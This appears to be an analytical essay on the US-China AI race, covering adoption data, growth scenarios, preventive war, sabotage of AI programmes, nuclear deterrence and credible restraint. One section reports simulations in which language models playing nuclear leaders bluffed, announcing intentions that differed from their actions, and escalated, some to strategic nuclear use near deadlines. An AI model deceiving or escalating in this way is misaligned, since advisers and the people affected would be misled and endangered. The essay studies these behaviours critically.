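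Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks inventing a technology first matters less than most people assume. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the leading inventions. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

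Ding uses "diffusion" mainly for the spread of a technology within a country, while Davidson is concerned with spread between countries. The two arguments are compatible. If technology crosses borders easily, every great power has access to much the same inventions, and differences in growth come from how well each one uses them. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that he had focused on education and training institutions. A few brilliant laboratories cannot replace the many ordinary engineers a country needs to adapt a new technology to farms, hospitals and small firms.

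On this basis, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China because more of its training institutions meet a basic standard of quality, according to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In a 2023 paper, he found China much weaker at spreading technology than most accounts suggest, according to Lawfare. He advises the American government to concentrate on "running fast" and widen its base of AI engineers instead of restricting China's access to advanced technology. A government that followed his advice would not be making the effort that Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow the world.

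Some China specialists take the opposite view of who is ahead. Culbreth (2026) reports in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues China is "running a different kind of race", aiming for widespread use while American companies pursue general AI. China's "AI+" initiative promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. But the government's priorities don't show whether China's engineers and firms can achieve widespread use, which is what Ding's claim is about.

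### What the two countries have now

Surveys of adoption do not settle the matter. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three, which put different countries in front.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025: AI use in firms (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
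| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The SAS survey also found American firms slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. These surveys measure different things, and whether a firm "uses" AI is weak evidence of how much more it produces as a result. Microsoft's figure is probably the most useful for comparing countries, because it covers the whole working-age population. It implies about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, but growth depends more on the share of people using AI than on the number, and that share is clearly higher in the United States.

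The strongest case for a Chinese advantage rests on machines. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. But by Microsoft's figures its working-age population is about 4.4 times as large, so it had only about 16% more robots per working-age person. The total still matters for military production, because a country with more robots can expand weapons production with fewer new workers. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which would help it run data centres and automated factories.

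The United States has the advantage in computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply more than half of the world's cloud computing, and CSIS credits American firms with better chips and easier access to capital. Chinese firms have been slow to move to the cloud, which makes it harder for them to spread AI systems. Cloud sales are only a rough guide to who controls computing power, since the three American companies serve customers around the world and Chinese users could rent from them.

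Chinese developers may be behind at the frontier, but while growth is slow, a one-year lag barely changes the ratio between the Chinese and American economies. Chinese companies also release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and American firms use them. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If these models are good enough for American businesses, they are presumably good enough for Chinese ones, so slow adoption probably hurts most Chinese firms more than the weakness of the models does.

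The United States and China together accounted for more than 75% of net AI-related imports last year, according to IMF trade figures reported by Business Standard. If spending leads to growth, the two countries' lead over Europe and poorer countries is likely to grow more than the gap between them.

### How large a gap the evidence allows

Estimates of AI's effect on growth set an upper limit on how much AI could change the growth gap between two countries, because the gap changes most when one country gains the whole effect and the other gains nothing. The table applies this extreme assumption to the next ten years, starting with China at 65% of American output at market rates and growing 1.7 percentage points a year faster. If both countries gained equally from AI, China would reach 77% by the end.

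| Source of the estimate | Extra growth (points a year) | China's ratio if only the United States gains | China's ratio if only China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 76% | 78% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 72% | 83% |
| Rapid scenario, Forecasting Research Institute | 1.0 | 70% | 85% |
| All remote work automated in ten years, Jones and Tonetti | 1.7 | 65% | 91% |
| All machines improve like computers, Jones and Tonetti | 4.0 | 52% | 115% |

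The figures are approximate. The estimates from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel are for productivity, and output would rise somewhat more because higher productivity attracts investment. The last row uses the extra growth in 2030 from Jones and Tonetti's fast version, and the rate would be higher later in the decade.

Both countries will probably gain something from AI. The adoption data suggest that both are using it widely, with differences that vary by sector. If the country that benefited less still gained half as much as the other, each shift in the table would be about half as large. Under the first three estimates, AI would then change the growth gap by at most about half a point a year. A change of up to one point in either direction seems reasonable for the next decade, unless automation goes much faster than most economists expect.

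The United States is slightly more likely to gain an advantage over China, at least at first. Its workers use AI more, and services, where current AI is most useful, make up a larger share of its economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which should happen sooner in the United States because its wages are much higher than China's. The advantage could pass to China later in the decade if robots become as capable as software, because China already has the factories and electricity to deploy them in large numbers. China would also have more to gain from robots because its workforce is shrinking.

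A gap of several points a year would require AI to raise growth much faster than it has so far, and the other country to be unable to copy or rent the technology for years. If the United States grew at 30% a year while China kept growing at 4%, China's GDP would go from 65% of the US level to about a third in three years. Economists in the survey gave a low probability to rapid AI progress and expected only modest extra growth from it, while Aschenbrenner and the Bayesian Investor blogger treat growth of 30% as likely or at least quite possible. Even if they are right about growth, China may be able to copy the technology, since export controls on chips have not prevented it from developing useful models.

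Small effects on growth could still decide whether China reaches parity with the United States. On present trends, China would be just short of the 80% parity threshold after ten years. An extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth in China would take it over the threshold by then, while the same increase in the United States would leave China at 74%. A 20% rise in the yuan would have a larger effect than either.

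Growth may also be a poor early sign of a shift in power. Jones points out that weak links can slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, because damaging one essential step can stop a whole process. An AI that is superhuman at software would raise GDP by only a few per cent, but someone could use it to break into a bank or a virology laboratory. A country could therefore become able to seriously harm its rival before its own economy grew noticeably faster.

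## Fear of a rival's AI lead as a motive for attack

Suppose that AI gave the United States a sudden and growing lead over China. According to power transition theory, this would make a great war less likely, because the United States would regain its preponderance and China's leaders would stop expecting to win a contest over the international order. In the bargaining models, the same lead could cause a war, because China's leaders would expect their chance of winning to fall and might prefer to fight while it was still reasonable.

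### Preponderance or a closing window

Organski asked how states behave once one of them is far ahead, while the commitment problem arises when the gap is still opening, so both could be right. A completed American surge might bring a long peace, and the last few years before it was complete might be the most dangerous. Organski and Kugler's four peaceful cases of preponderance do little to settle whether those years would be dangerous, because a country that has been weak for decades is not about to lose its chance to attack.

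An American surge would also reverse the usual roles, because the challenger would be the declining power and would have the motive for preventive war.

Faster growth alone would probably not give a rival a motive to attack. If AI added 10 percentage points a year to American growth and nothing to China's, China's share of the two countries' combined output would fall from 39% to 22% in ten years. If that share is also China's chance of winning a war, the decline is too small in Powell's model to start one that would destroy a fifth of what the two are fighting over. But if the American chance of winning were going to rise from 61% to near certainty, China would do better to attack at once if the rise took a year, but not if it took four.

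The argument that an AI lead could provoke a preventive war depends on the lead arriving quickly and having military effects. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that people expect from AGI: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Only explosive growth would appear directly in the GDP figures that power transition researchers use. A government could therefore fear a rival gaining the other three even while its own share of world output was rising.

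### The four beliefs behind an attack

The fear is that a rival's AI lead will give it a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst use of such a lead "trampling", when its holder threatens another country's survival. To attack to prevent trampling, a government would have to believe that the advantage is possible, that its rival will soon have it, that the rival would use it for trampling, and that an attack would prevent it.

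A simple calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities that a government gives to the four beliefs in that order, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer from trampling and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ > *C* ÷ *L*.

The table shows the left side for several sets of beliefs. The numbers are only illustrations.

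| Advantage is possible | Rival will soon have it | Rival would trample | Attack would stop it | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 90% | 22% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 15% |

A government can be fairly confident of each belief and still doubt that all of them are true, and doubt about any one greatly weakens the whole chain. If attacking would certainly lead to a nuclear war as bad as being trampled, *C* would be at least as large as *L*, and no set of beliefs could justify it. But if secret sabotage had a 5% chance of provoking such a war and few other drawbacks, *C* would be about 5% of *L*, and a government that gave each belief a 50% chance of being true would have a slight reason to go ahead. Leaders do not multiply probabilities like this, and some would refuse any risk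 of nuclear war. Still, the calculation suggests that sabotage is a much more likely response than open war.

#### Is the advantage near?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, which reduces the risk of preventive war for now. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many people now expect this much sooner. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks a country would then need more than a few years to spread it through its economy and armed forces. If he is right, a rival would have time to respond in ways other than war.

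Governments may also find it hard to tell how close a rival is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI might not arrive at a definite moment that outsiders could observe. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, this uncertainty could increase pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size. Debs and Monteiro's argument about secret weapons programmes supports the first possibility, since a government that cannot see what its rival is building may attack on suspicion.

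#### Would an attack work?

An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations or the AI models themselves, and could also kill, threaten or bribe researchers. Mueller adds that some of these attacks would cost very little, unlike almost anything in conventional war. This weakens the usual argument for defence, because a government might try a cheap attack even if it was unlikely to succeed.

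Stopping a rival's programme for good would be much harder than delaying it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. On that view, an attack would delay the threat without removing it, and the attacker might have to repeat it every few years against a better-defended and angrier opponent.

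Evidence of danger might also come too late. Rendall and colleagues think states would be most willing to risk war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But by then the attacker might have only months to act, and the rival could already have copied its model to many places. An earlier attack would be more likely to succeed, but leaders would have much weaker grounds for ordering it.

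#### Attack or theft?

A government that fell behind could also steal the technology instead of attacking. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let Americans develop AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. They would then want spies inside American laboratories, and an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. After 1945, the Soviet Union similarly did not attack the United States while only the Americans had nuclear weapons, but used stolen designs to build its own bomb by 1949.

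CNAS recommends that the American government prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first. Theft works only if the follower has enough time to use what it steals, so it is a weaker alternative to attack if the leader's advantage would become decisive within months. The follower also needs the chips and electricity to run the stolen system.

### Who expects sabotage, and who expects war?

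The best-known argument that rivals would interfere is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a name that imitates mutually assured destruction, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Every government should foresee this and so decide against making such a bid.

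The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so the threat can work for decades without anyone carrying it out. Under MAIM, the threatened act is itself a preventive attack on a country that may have used no force. Governments would also have to agree on what separates a bid for dominance from ordinary AI research, or one side could sabotage a programme that the other regarded as harmless. If sabotage only delays a programme, a country may decide to keep racing and rebuild after each attack.

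*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a means of controlling AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning. Their strategy would make the country's AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. In the calculation above, this lowers the chance that an attack would work.

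RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak are more sceptical about war. Their July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists six ways AI could cause a major war, though its title adds that it "probably won't". One is preventive war. Another, as RAND summarises it, is that a state that gains large military or economic advantages from AI may see new opportunities for aggression. In that case the country that had pulled ahead would attack, as its rival had feared.

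The positions of Hendrycks's group and Burdette's group on the likelihood of preventive conflict are closer than Patell and Guest suggest by putting them at opposite extremes. Hendrycks's group expect sabotage, while the title of the RAND article by Burdette's group refers to a "big war". Someone could expect a good deal of hacking and spying between AI programmes and still think a war over AI was unlikely. The disagreement would then be about whether sabotage would stay limited.

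Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they argue that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their most concrete worry is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race for AI could make a crisis there more likely to become a war, even if neither government would have attacked the other over AI alone. This seems more plausible than a surprise strike on data centres, because both countries already prepare for a war over Taiwan.

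CNAS concludes that building AGI would not by itself make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. But it expects the race to build AGI to raise the risk of military conflict, and it treats the period when one state is on the cusp of AGI as a separate phase. It recommends that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise would not commit the government to an attack and could persuade officials that intervention was a bad idea, but the recommendation shows that the dominant state might consider preventive action too.

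#### Should the dangerous period be short?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In a work with colleagues, Kreps argues that the danger comes mostly from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten this period. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a government which thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first".

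As with the length of the parity period, the answer depends on how much haste raises the yearly risk. Kreps's argument also assumes an open race, which is doubtful because Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. In a fast, secret race, states would have little warning and poor information.

Leaders' beliefs also matter more here than in an ordinary power transition, because governments can measure a rival's output but can only guess at the future effects of AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to gain its advantages or to deny them to rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up their answer in *Import AI 430* (2025) as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma in warning officials about powerful AI, which helps them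 to prepare but may also persuade them that a rival's programme is worth attacking.

### Could AI remove nuclear retaliation?

A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is very hard to dominate, however advanced its rival's AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could gain unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others. It is unclear whether AI could undermine deterrence in this way.

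James Fearon, whose 1995 paper set out the bargaining puzzle, thinks an AI lead is very unlikely to let a state overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he says the state would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. This would take thousands of successful steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

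Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 100 separate launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and the launchers fail independently, its chance of destroying all 300 is about 5%. To have a 99% chance of destroying 100 launchers, it would need a success rate of about 99.99% against each. The launchers might not fail independently, since a cyberattack on the command system could disable many at once. Fearon answers that governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use printed code tables. He also thinks a cyberattack would usually disable weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them physically or overthrow the government.

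A defender could also make an attack harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding weapons in remote places. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. Against a missile shield, a country could use manoeuvring missiles or underwater drones, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory. Fearon points out that governments already fail to stop drug smuggling, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

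If this argument is right, a declining state has an alternative to preventive war. A government that feared an American advantage could spend money on hiding and protecting its weapons, which would be far cheaper and safer than attacking a nuclear power. Fearon accepts that these countermeasures could be dangerous too. An arms race to restore the ability to retaliate would carry its own risks, and the discovery of foreign nuclear bombs hidden in an American city would start a crisis at least as serious as the Cuban missile crisis.

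Fearon grants that AI able to control people's minds could defeat all these measures, though he thinks people would then have worse problems than nuclear weapons. His reasoning also depends on countries having enough time to take these measures. Disconnecting a command network or building submarines can take years, so a country whose rival advanced very quickly might not finish. He acknowledges that delays could matter in conventional war, where the first country to use AI for targeting might seize disputed territory. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

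Winter-Levy and Lalwani, like Fearon, discuss what AI could do, but Mueller points out that preventive war depends on what leaders think it can do. A frightened government might act to prevent a disarming strike even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but sees more risk in an intense crisis or the early days of a war, when each side fears that the other will strike first. In Powell's terms, this is a commitment problem created by the advantage of attacking first.

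### Could the leader promise restraint?

The commitment problem would disappear if the leading state could credibly promise not to abuse its advantage. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten adversaries' survival, even if AI would let the United States do so easily. The United States could still take the lead in AI under this approach, whereas Hendrycks's group would prefer to preserve a balance of capabilities.

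The argument for restraint is based on self-interest. War with a comparable power would be extremely costly even for the winner, so the United States might gain by giving up the ability to overpower its rivals. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

#### Costly signals and foreclosure guarantees

A promise that costs nothing carries little information, because an aggressive government would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, which either reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. They divide the costs into four kinds, which differ in when a government pays them and whether it can avoid or recover them.

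| Signal | When the government pays | What its later conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks the promise |
| Sunk costs | Now | Nothing, since it cannot recover the cost |
| Instalment costs | Later | Nothing, since it must pay anyway |
| Reducible costs | Now | It can recover some of the cost |

The most familiar way for a state to make its promises credible is to tie its hands. A US president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a leader who gained by breaking a promise to an adversary. Other governments usually hold a state to its word by threatening to treat it worse in future, but they could do little to a state that dominated them all.

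A "foreclosure guarantee" would make trampling very difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wanted. This is a stronger answer to the commitment problem, because rivals would not have to trust anyone's intentions, but it is much harder to arrange. Patell and Guest discuss limiting AI systems through their hardware, along with more speculative mechanisms such as escrow, "active shields" and automatic degradation, some of which need technology that does not yet exist. They think the government could begin some steps now, including diplomacy, changes to war powers, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The government could later rewrite those documents, so this last step would reassure a rival only if other institutions made such changes slow or visible.

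#### Why large shifts and new leaders weaken promises

Patell and Guest identify two reasons why promises are less credible when a decisive strategic advantage is at stake. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a much richer and stronger state. For example, if the United States agreed to forfeit $1 trillion for breaking its promise, the penalty would be about 3% of its current output, but only 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, break it once it had the advantage, and pay the penalty.

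The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders may change their minds when great power comes within reach. Models of costly signals usually assume instead that each state has a fixed character that others are trying to discover. If each new administration had a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's promise, the chance that five in a row would keep it would be only 59%. A signal that convincingly showed today's president was peaceful would provide very little evidence about the president twenty years from now.

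Both problems are serious, but Patell and Guest argue that a rival may need less reassurance than this suggests. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one, and it may expect to catch up later. If it expected to catch up within eight years, the promise would have to survive only two administrations, and in the same example it has an 81% chance of doing so.

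The earlier calculation shows how much these doubts help. Suppose an attack would do China a tenth as much harm as being trampled. If China's leaders were 90% sure of each of the other three beliefs, they would have reason to attack once they put the chance of being trampled above about 14%. If they were only 60% sure of each, the threshold would be about 46%. A worried but uncertain rival is therefore much easier to reassure than one convinced of the danger. For the same reason, American officials who boast about using AI to dominate the world make restraint harder, even if no adviser takes the boast seriously.

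Private companies build the AI systems that rivals fear, so the American government might not control them. Patell and Guest answer that the government could buy these systems and that rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the state anyway. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A promise that covered only the armed forces would probably not satisfy them.

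Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI programmes: protecting them, threatening retaliation and reassuring rivals. A country has too many vulnerable sites to protect them all, and it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate for sabotage if it cannot prove who was responsible. Reassurance does not require such proof, but the rival has to trust it. A government would probably have to combine these methods, but they can conflict. Moving AI development into secret, well-guarded sites would make it harder to attack, but it would also make the leading country's promises harder to check.

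### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody has seen how governments would behave in a crisis over advanced AI, but some researchers have used language models to simulate decisions in other crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne asked, among other things, whether the models would reproduce power transition theory's predictions about rising and declining states.

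Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The games covered seven scenarios, including tests of an alliance, competition for resources and threats to a regime's survival. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

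The models often bluffed, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. If leaders behaved this way, a state losing ground would be unlikely to accept its decline quietly.

In Payne's games, the result most relevant to preventive war was the effect of deadlines. Claude won all its games against other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This resembles the reasoning of a leader who thinks the chance to act is running out.

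The resemblance is weak evidence about real leaders, though. The scenarios stated the time limits, so the models did not have to judge whether an opportunity would pass. Deciding that a rival's lead is near and permanent is the hardest part of the argument for preventive war, and a stated deadline removes most of that difficulty. The models may also have been repeating ideas from their training data, which probably includes much writing about deterrence and rising powers.

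The sample is also small. Each model played only twelve games against the others. Judging by its percentages, GPT-5.2 played four of them without a deadline and eight with one. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. An earlier comparison he cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

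AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* responds to alarm about AI and nuclear weapons with the related objection that people would still decide whether to use the weapons. On that view, how a model behaves when playing a president matters less than the advice it might give a real one. A model that treated every closing window of opportunity as a reason to escalate would be a dangerous adviser, particularly to a government that already feared its rival's AI.

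## How some powers have passed others without war

Real governments have sometimes accommodated their opponents, though no model in Payne's simulated crises chose to. When a rising power has passed an older one peacefully, researchers usually point to concessions by the older power, the rising power's acceptance of the existing order, the strength of the older power's allies, or nuclear weapons. Most of these took years to have an effect, and fast AI-driven growth might not allow that long.

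### Britain gives way in the Americas

The best-known concessions are those Britain made to the United States from the 1890s. In 1895, Britain and Venezuela were disputing the border of British Guiana. In July the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration and claimed that the United States was "practically sovereign" on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December, President Grover Cleveland asked Congress for a commission to decide the border and said that the United States should resist if Britain took more than its share. The British cabinet gave way in January 1896. The arbitrators awarded Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, so its real concession was accepting the American right to intervene.

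Britain made other concessions to the United States. An 1850 treaty prevented either country from controlling or fortifying a Central American canal alone. Britain released the United States from this restriction in the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901, after the US Senate had insisted on changing an earlier version. In the winter of 1902–03, Britain joined Germany and Italy in blockading Venezuela to collect debts, but accepted arbitration after American opinion turned hostile. In October 1903, the British judge on the tribunal for Alaska's border with Canada voted with the three Americans against the two Canadians.

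Britain then withdrew its forces. In 1905 the Admiralty abolished its Pacific squadron and scaled back the dockyards at Halifax and Esquimalt, on Canada's Atlantic and Pacific coasts, to concentrate ships in European waters. The last British garrisons left Canada in 1906. Britain took about ten years to accept American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere.

### Why Britain conceded

Britain and the United States shared a language, a legal tradition and representative government, which may explain why Britain's concessions felt safe. British leaders expected a stronger America to press them over canals and borders but not to threaten the British Isles, which made the commitment problem much milder. These ties cannot explain why Britain began to concede in the 1890s, because most of them already existed in 1812, when the two countries fought, and in 1861, when they nearly did.

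Threats elsewhere explain the timing better. Days before the British cabinet gave way in January 1896, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid. Britain nearly fought France over the upper Nile in 1898, fought the Boers from 1899 to 1902, and watched Germany start building a large battle fleet. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Russia was an autocracy, so Britain was willing to make deals with countries that shared few of its institutions.

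The gap in resources also mattered. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, and Britain could not have held Canada's long land border from across the Atlantic. Resisting the United States would have risked a war that Britain would probably lose, over places that were not vital to it. One case is not enough to separate these explanations with confidence, but other threats and American strength seem to explain most of Britain's behaviour, with shared institutions making the choice easier.

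These conditions are mostly absent today. The United States has no rival more dangerous than China to concentrate on, and its economy is still larger than China's at market exchange rates. Control of Taiwan's chip factories could also strengthen China in every later dispute, whereas Alaskan inlets added little to American power.

Britain also had a lot of time. The American economy had passed Britain's in the early 1870s, more than twenty years before the Venezuelan crisis. British leaders then made their concessions one by one, and after each one they could see whether the United States would demand something bigger, such as Canada. If China gained on the United States by 10 percentage points a year, the parity period would last about four years. An American government could make several concessions in that time, but it would learn much less about Chinese intentions between them.

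Spain and Portugal show that accommodation can be quick if someone can enforce the bargain. After Columbus's voyage of 1492, the pope drew a line dividing new lands between the two countries. Portugal's king rejected it, and the two governments agreed in 1494 to move the line west. According to the Belfer Center, they avoided war mainly because neither could easily afford one and because the pope's rulings were backed by the threat of excommunication, which mattered to monarchs whose legitimacy depended on the Church. The treaty held even after Portugal learned that Spain had received much the better part of the Americas. The pope partly solved what Powell calls the commitment problem, because a king who broke the agreement would have lost something he valued more than territory. No authority has similar power over China and the United States.

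### Giving the challenger a larger share

A challenger may also come to accept the order, which leaves it much less to fight about when it overtakes the leading power. It may do so because it has grown rich under the existing rules, because its firms and officials have come to depend on them, or because the older powers give it more say in making them. The American economy, for example, grew with British investment and access to British markets. If Organski was right that dissatisfaction is the gap between the benefits leaders think they deserve and those they get, keeping a challenger satisfied requires changing the order roughly as fast as the challenger grows.

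International institutions have changed much more slowly. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to raise China's quota, which largely determines its votes and contributions, from about 4% of the total to 6.4%. The change took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. China's quota is still about 6.4%, though the country produces almost 17% of world output at market rates. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945.

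A five-year delay like the IMF's matters little at today's growth rates. With a growth gap of 1.7 points, China's output would rise by about 9% relative to America's in that time. With a gap of 10 points, it would rise by about 65%, so the agreed share would be badly out of date before it came into force. Governments can act faster when they have to. The leaders of the G20 countries first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but no country had to give up votes to hold that meeting.

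More votes might not satisfy a challenger. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, distinguish gaining votes in an institution from changing how it works. They would count it as a real transition if China led the IMF and lent money without conditions. They find that China defends many existing institutions, while the United States has become increasingly revisionist. If so, China's leaders may be more satisfied with the formal rules than with the American alliances and military bases around their country, which voting reform would do little to change.

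### Why the leader's allies have mattered

Power transition theorists attribute the defeat of past challengers partly to the dominant state's allies. The dominant state usually has rich and powerful allies, because states that benefit from the international order's rules want to preserve them. A challenger attracts dissatisfied states, which tend to be weaker, and its rapid growth can frighten its neighbours.

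Germany is the main example of a power that overtook the leading state but not the coalition defending the order. By Organski and Kugler's figures, its output in 1913 was 119% of Britain's. Britain's partners therefore had to add only 19% of British output to match Germany alone, and France and Russia together added far more. Germany had Austria-Hungary on its side, but the United States joined its enemies in 1917.

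The coalition that defeated Germany in the First World War did not prevent the war. German leaders in 1914 were unsure whether Britain would fight, and few expected an American army in France. Allies keep the peace only if the challenger believes in advance that they will fight. Since 1949, the United States has used formal treaties and troops stationed abroad to try to make clear that it would defend its allies.

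Allies also increase the time a challenger needs to catch up. In Mazarr's figures for 2021, the United States produced about 75% of the combined output of itself, Japan, Australia and Taiwan. The table assumes that this share has not changed since 2021, that the allies grow as fast as the United States, and that China starts at 65% of American output.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years until China reaches 80% of the United States | Years until China reaches 80% of the four together |
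|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 12 | 29 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

At today's growth gap, the three allies would delay parity by about 17 years. With a 10-point gap, the delay would be less than three years, and with a 30-point gap, about one. These estimates are probably too high, since Japan's output has fallen in dollar terms since 2021. The allies would give the United States more time if AI raised their growth too, which depends on whether American companies sell them the technology and whether the American government allows the sales.

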